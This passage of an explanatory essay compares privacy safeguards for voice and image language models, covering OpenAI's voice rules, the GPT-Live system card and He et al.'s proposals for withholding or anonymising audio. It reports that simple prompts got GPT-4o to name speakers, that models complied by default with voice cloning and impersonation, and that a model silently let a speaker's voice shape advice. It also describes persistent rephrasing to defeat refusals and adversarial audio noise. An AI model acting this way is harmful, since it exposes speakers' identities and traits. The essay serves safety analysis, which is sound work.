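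Another example does prohibit the model from acting on a guess it makes from an image, even if it doesn't state the guess. A user wearing traditional clothes on a video call asks for dinner recipes. The model should ask what cuisines or ingredients the user likes, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to suggest dishes from the culture that the clothes seem to indicate. The case also shows why such rules need examples, since the recipe suggestion would look attentive to someone who read only a transcript.

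The Spec's rule against erotica and extreme gore covers "erotic or violent visceral noises" as well as text and pictures. A filter that checks only transcripts cannot enforce the part about noises.

The section on voice conversations applies to both of OpenAI's designs, the cascaded "Standard" mode and the end-to-end "Advanced" mode, and a system message specifies which one is in use. Instructions about the nuances of sound matter only in Advanced mode. The model should be willing to speak in any accent on request, without exaggeration or stereotypes, but it should not change its accent or manner of speaking unless the user explicitly asks. In one example, a user asks about Mount Everest, and the model breaks this rule by answering in a Nepalese accent without being asked. If the user does ask for the accent, adding "my friend" and references to brave sherpas is also a violation, because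 only the sound should change.

This rule would incidentally prevent a model from shifting towards the listener's accent to win their trust, though a company could still choose a voice with a similar accent before the call.

In the February 2025 version, OpenAI described the chapter on limits as "comprehensive", meaning that it covers all the reasons the company intends its models to refuse requests. But in the October version, OpenAI warns that the public document may not include every detail, and refers to policies that are not public. So if the document has no explicit rule on some act involving a face or voice, OpenAI may expect the model to apply a general rule, or it may have written a specific one and kept it private.

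### Refusing, hedging, fixing the voice, asking consent and withholding

A written rule does nothing until someone enforces it. The main techniques differ in when they take effect.

| Technique | When it takes effect | What legitimate users may lose | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | After the model has processed the face or voice | Harmless answers, such as the name of a long-dead mathematician | Rephrase the request |
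| Hedging | In the wording of the answer | A definite answer | Ignore the hedge |
| Fixing the output voice | While the model speaks | A copy of their own voice | Use another company's software |
| Requiring consent or approval | Before the customer gets access | Speed; access for people who can't complete the procedure | Give false consent |
| Withholding the signal | Before the model receives the input | Help that depends on the missing sound or image | Find the same information in the words or scene |

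Refusal is cheap for a developer because the same training already teaches the model to decline other requests. It also leaves the ability in place, so a determined user can keep trying. If a refusal fails with probability p on each attempt, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a failure rate of 2%, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 50% after 35 attempts. Real failures are not random, and a user who finds one prompt that works can reuse it and share it. The formula therefore only roughly illustrates why a high average score offers little protection against a persistent user. It applies more to stalkers than to casual users, most of whom will give up after one refusal.

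Since GPT-5, OpenAI has preferred what it calls a safe completion, in which the model briefly explains why it can't give the full answer and then helps with the rest. If a user uploads the station photograph, the model could reply that it doesn't name people from their faces, then describe the clothes and the platform. This is a clear improvement for blind users, who would otherwise lose the description as well as the name, but it doesn't make the refusal harder to circumvent.

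Speech makes it harder to enforce a policy after a reply has started. During a GPT-Live conversation, OpenAI's systems check both the user's input and the model's output, and they can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Interrupting a long sexual story after ten seconds prevents most of it, but a name takes so little time to say that interrupting "That's Maria Lopez" after one second may be too late. To prevent the model from identifying someone, a developer needs a check that finishes before the sound is played, or a model that doesn't begin the answer.

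Hedging protects the speaker even less, because a hedged answer still reveals the information. A landlord who rejects a caller because a model labeled the accent "possibly Nigerian" does the same harm as one who got a definite answer.

Consent and approval requirements shift the work of preventing misuse from the model to people. Microsoft can ask why a customer wants to match faces, and a voice-cloning company can ask for a recording from the speaker. These checks use information that a model rarely has in a conversation. But they scale badly, since OpenAI could not interview each of the 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT every week. Approval makes sense for a few powerful functions, but ordinary conversations need rules that work without it.

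None of the first four techniques reliably stops a model from letting a speaker's voice influence its answer without saying so, as GPT-4o seems to have done in its advice on promotions. Only withholding the voice from the model that makes the decision prevents this.

### The principle of least privilege

The case for withholding rests on the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied to computer systems in 1975. Banks also limit employees' access to what their jobs require. A teller can look up a customer's name and balance but usually can't see their credit history, which a loan officer may need. This reduces the damage a careless or dishonest teller can do.

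A developer who applies the principle to voices asks whether a task needs an end-to-end model and, if so, which features of the sound it needs. Even a pronunciation tutor, which depends on how the speaker sounds, doesn't need to identify the speaker.

Information theory explains why withholding can succeed where refusal fails. Let a be a trait such as the speaker's sex, x the recording, T(x) the part of it that reaches the model and r the reply. Write I(a; r) for the mutual information between the trait and the reply, which measures how much the reply reduces an observer's uncertainty about the trait. If everything the model receives about this speaker comes through T(x), then

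I(a; r) ≤ I(a; T(x))

By the data-processing inequality, no prompt can make the reply reveal more about the speaker than T(x), the input the model received. With refusal training alone, T(x) is the whole recording, so this limit offers no useful protection and the speaker's privacy depends entirely on the model's behaviour.

A model that receives only a transcript of speech can infer no more about the speaker than the words reveal. "The last train has gone" reveals almost nothing, but if a caller mentions her pregnancy, the transcript still reveals her sex. Withholding the sound therefore doesn't prevent the harms that speech shares with text.

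#### What transcription costs

A cascaded pipeline loses the vocal cues that a child is asking about a power drill, a caller is distressed or a remark is sarcastic. He et al. accept that some tasks need such information, but object that developers have published little systematic evidence of how much end-to-end processing improves practical tasks, so nobody can weigh the benefit against the risk.

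OpenAI has since published some evidence about GPT-Live, mostly about timing. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over an earlier voice model on a test of pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. Speak, a language-learning company, found that its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often than with earlier systems that waited for a turn to end. Another customer replaced a cascade and removed 23,000 lines of code. OpenAI selected these customers' accounts for a product announcement, so they are weak evidence of typical results, but they show why a business might prefer an end-to-end model even if it doesn't care about speakers' accents.

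Good timing depends on when someone is speaking and whether they seem to have finished, and hardly at all on who they are. Under the principle of least privilege, a developer could try to give a model the pauses and intonation that signal the end of a turn while removing most of what identifies the voice. OpenAI's results do not show that a model needs the rest of the audio signal to improve its timing.

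GPT-Live can delegate harder questions to another model, and OpenAI's sample code passes that model the conversation's context as text. This suggests a compromise for companies that screen job applicants. GPT-Live could conduct the interview, and a text model could judge the transcript without receiving the applicant's voice.

This arrangement protects the applicant only if the voice model passes on the words unchanged. A summary such as "the candidate sounded hesitant" would tell the text model how the applicant spoke. The voice model may also change the interview itself by asking a hesitant speaker easier or fewer questions. The company would also have to choose the text model carefully. In its system card, OpenAI states that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it, and developers may now connect GPT-Live to another company's model.

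#### Stripping a voice of its identity

When instructions to the model are not enough, a developer could alter the recording before the model receives it. He et al. suggest changing features such as pitch and formants, the frequencies that a speaker's throat and mouth amplify. Formants help to distinguish vowels and speakers. Software could make the voice of the stranger at the station unlike the original while keeping the words, the pace and perhaps the tired tone.

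A developer could also disguise the voices in the training data so that the model doesn't learn to connect them with names. The model could still estimate a new speaker's age or identify their accent, since neither requires recognizing the speaker.

Researchers have worked on voice anonymisation for years, but in 2025 He and colleagues described its use with audio language models as unexplored. The main difficulty is that the same features of speech can carry both wanted and unwanted information. Pitch helps reveal a speaker's sex, but it also distinguishes a question from a statement and conveys emotion. An accent suggests where someone comes from, but a pronunciation tutor has to process it. In terms of the inequality, if the task requires a feature that is correlated with a, no choice of T can both preserve the feature completely and reduce I(a; T(x)) to zero.

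Partial removal can still be worthwhile. Shifting the average pitch of a learner's voice would make it harder to match with a named recording, while leaving most of the accent for the tutor to correct. But a developer would need to test the disguise against software trained to undo it, because a human listener's failure to recognise the voice is weak evidence that the disguise works.

#### Blurring faces

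Developers can blur faces in photographs, reportedly a safeguard for GPT-4V. This is more drastic than transcribing speech, because it removes the part of a portrait that most users care about, while a transcript loses the delivery of a remark but keeps its content. Face-detection software also has to work on every picture, and it may miss a face in profile or blur one in a museum painting.

The rest of a photograph can still identify someone whose face is blurred. The station photograph would still show the name badge, the clothes and the clock, and some models named the person in a famous photograph after researchers had replaced the face. Blurring therefore works best when nothing else in the image would identify a stranger, which is also the most important case.

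In principle, software could replace each face with an artificial one that has the same expression and gaze. This would resemble voice anonymisation and preserve more of the picture than blurring does, but the model would then describe features that the real person doesn't have. A plausible false description would be worse than a blur for a blind woman who wants to know what her grandson looks like.

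#### Whether refusal training makes this unnecessary

The critics He and colleagues anticipate, who prefer refusal training in every modality, would find this needlessly complicated. They might add that images already create similar risks, so audio needs no special treatment. They might also argue that a single method is simpler to maintain and preserves the model's abilities for people with good reasons to use them.

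He et al. concede that sufficiently robust training could reduce the risks, but argue that current training is not robust, since simple prompts got GPT-4o to name speakers. They also argue that audio permits finer control than images, so it would be a mistake to forgo transcription just because photographs have no equivalent.

The reply is convincing for tasks that need only words, where the developer gives up little and gains protection that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It is less convincing for an assistant such as GPT-Live, which appeals to people partly because it responds to how a conversation sounds. Such an assistant can't work from a transcript alone, so until stripping works well, most of the protection has to come from training and classifiers. A developer can also combine the two approaches by withholding what a task doesn't need and training the model to behave well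 with the rest.

A separate argument concerns security. An attacker with access to an end-to-end model's weights can trace every step from the answer back to the waveform, and so work out what faint noise to add to a recording to change the model's behaviour. In a cascade, the noise has to change the transcript first, which makes the attack easier to notice because someone can read the altered words. But speech recognition programs have their own weaknesses, and one of the attacks that He and colleagues cite targeted such a program.

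### What OpenAI published about GPT-Live

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, dated 8 July 2026, describes how internal and external red teamers tested the models in several languages. They tested first before any safety training and then in two further rounds. The topics included speaker identification, impersonation, the identification of sensitive traits, and voices that sound like a child's.

The card also contains two tables of scores, one for prompts from real users and one for synthetic prompts. Both have rows for sexual content, illicit behaviour, mental health, personal data, emotional reliance and self-harm, and the synthetic table adds hate and gore. Neither has a row for naming speakers, imitating people or inferring traits.

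The row most likely to overlap with these acts is personal data.

| Personal data test | Earlier voice model | GPT-Live-1 | Earlier small model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real users | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Synthetic prompts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

OpenAI does not define the category in the card, so it could include requests to name a speaker or cover only matters such as home addresses. Even if it includes those requests, the scores would be a poor measure of whether the model recognises real people by voice and names them. As in the tests of emotional reliance, the model received only the synthetic prompts as audio, and a speech program had generated that audio. If such a prompt asks "Whose voice is this?", the voice may not belong to any real person, though the test could still detect a model that guesses.

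The red teaming results are also hard to interpret. Early findings led OpenAI to concentrate on areas such as sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI reports that the models complied by default with requests for voice cloning and impersonation, but it doesn't say whether they also complied with requests to identify speakers or their traits. It also doesn't give the number of attempts or failures. OpenAI says later rounds showed that the safeguards were robust for the problems it had identified, but it is unclear whether these included naming speakers.

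The explanation may be harmless. Red teamers look for unexpected failures and change their approach as they learn, so their results do not always yield a meaningful percentage. If GPT-Live consistently refused to name speakers, OpenAI might have seen no need for a new test. But in 2024 OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for risks including speaker identification, unauthorised voice generation and ungrounded inference, and published the scores. The later card contains less evidence about the harms most specific to audio, even though OpenAI designed more of its tests around speech.

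### What outsiders can check

Anyone who uses ChatGPT can easily test some rules from outside by listening for a change of voice, asking it to imitate a celebrity, or playing it a recording of a politician and asking who is speaking. Researchers could start with the clips that He and colleagues released, and they should vary how they phrase the request because GPT-4o's answers depended on the wording. He and colleagues used five system prompts and took the majority answer.

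Testing through the app covers the whole system, so if ChatGPT doesn't name anyone, a classifier may have blocked an answer the model would have given. This matters to businesses that build on the model through OpenAI's developer platform, where the safeguards may differ.

Checking whether a model silently uses a trait takes more work, because a tester needs many voices and has to guess which decisions to examine. Outsiders can't measure how often the voice classifier misses an imitation in ordinary use, because only OpenAI has the conversations. They also can't compare a model's behaviour with an unpublished policy.

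He et al. recommend that developers release their safety tests so that others can repeat them on new models. OpenAI could release the text of its prompts and licensed or synthetic recordings, but not users' conversations. However, a developer could train a model on a published test and raise the model's score without making it safer. A company could reduce this risk by publishing some of the questions and giving the rest to independent testers.

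Repeatable tests become more necessary with each release, because a new model can recognise more voices than its predecessor or refuse less often. LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026), a third-party catalogue, lists a second generation called GPT-Live-1.1, but the July card covers only GPT-Live-1 and its smaller version. For speaker identification, a useful card would report how often the model wrongly names people from recordings of real voices and how often it wrongly refuses to attribute a famous quotation. OpenAI has already published a similar pair of scores for GPT-4o.
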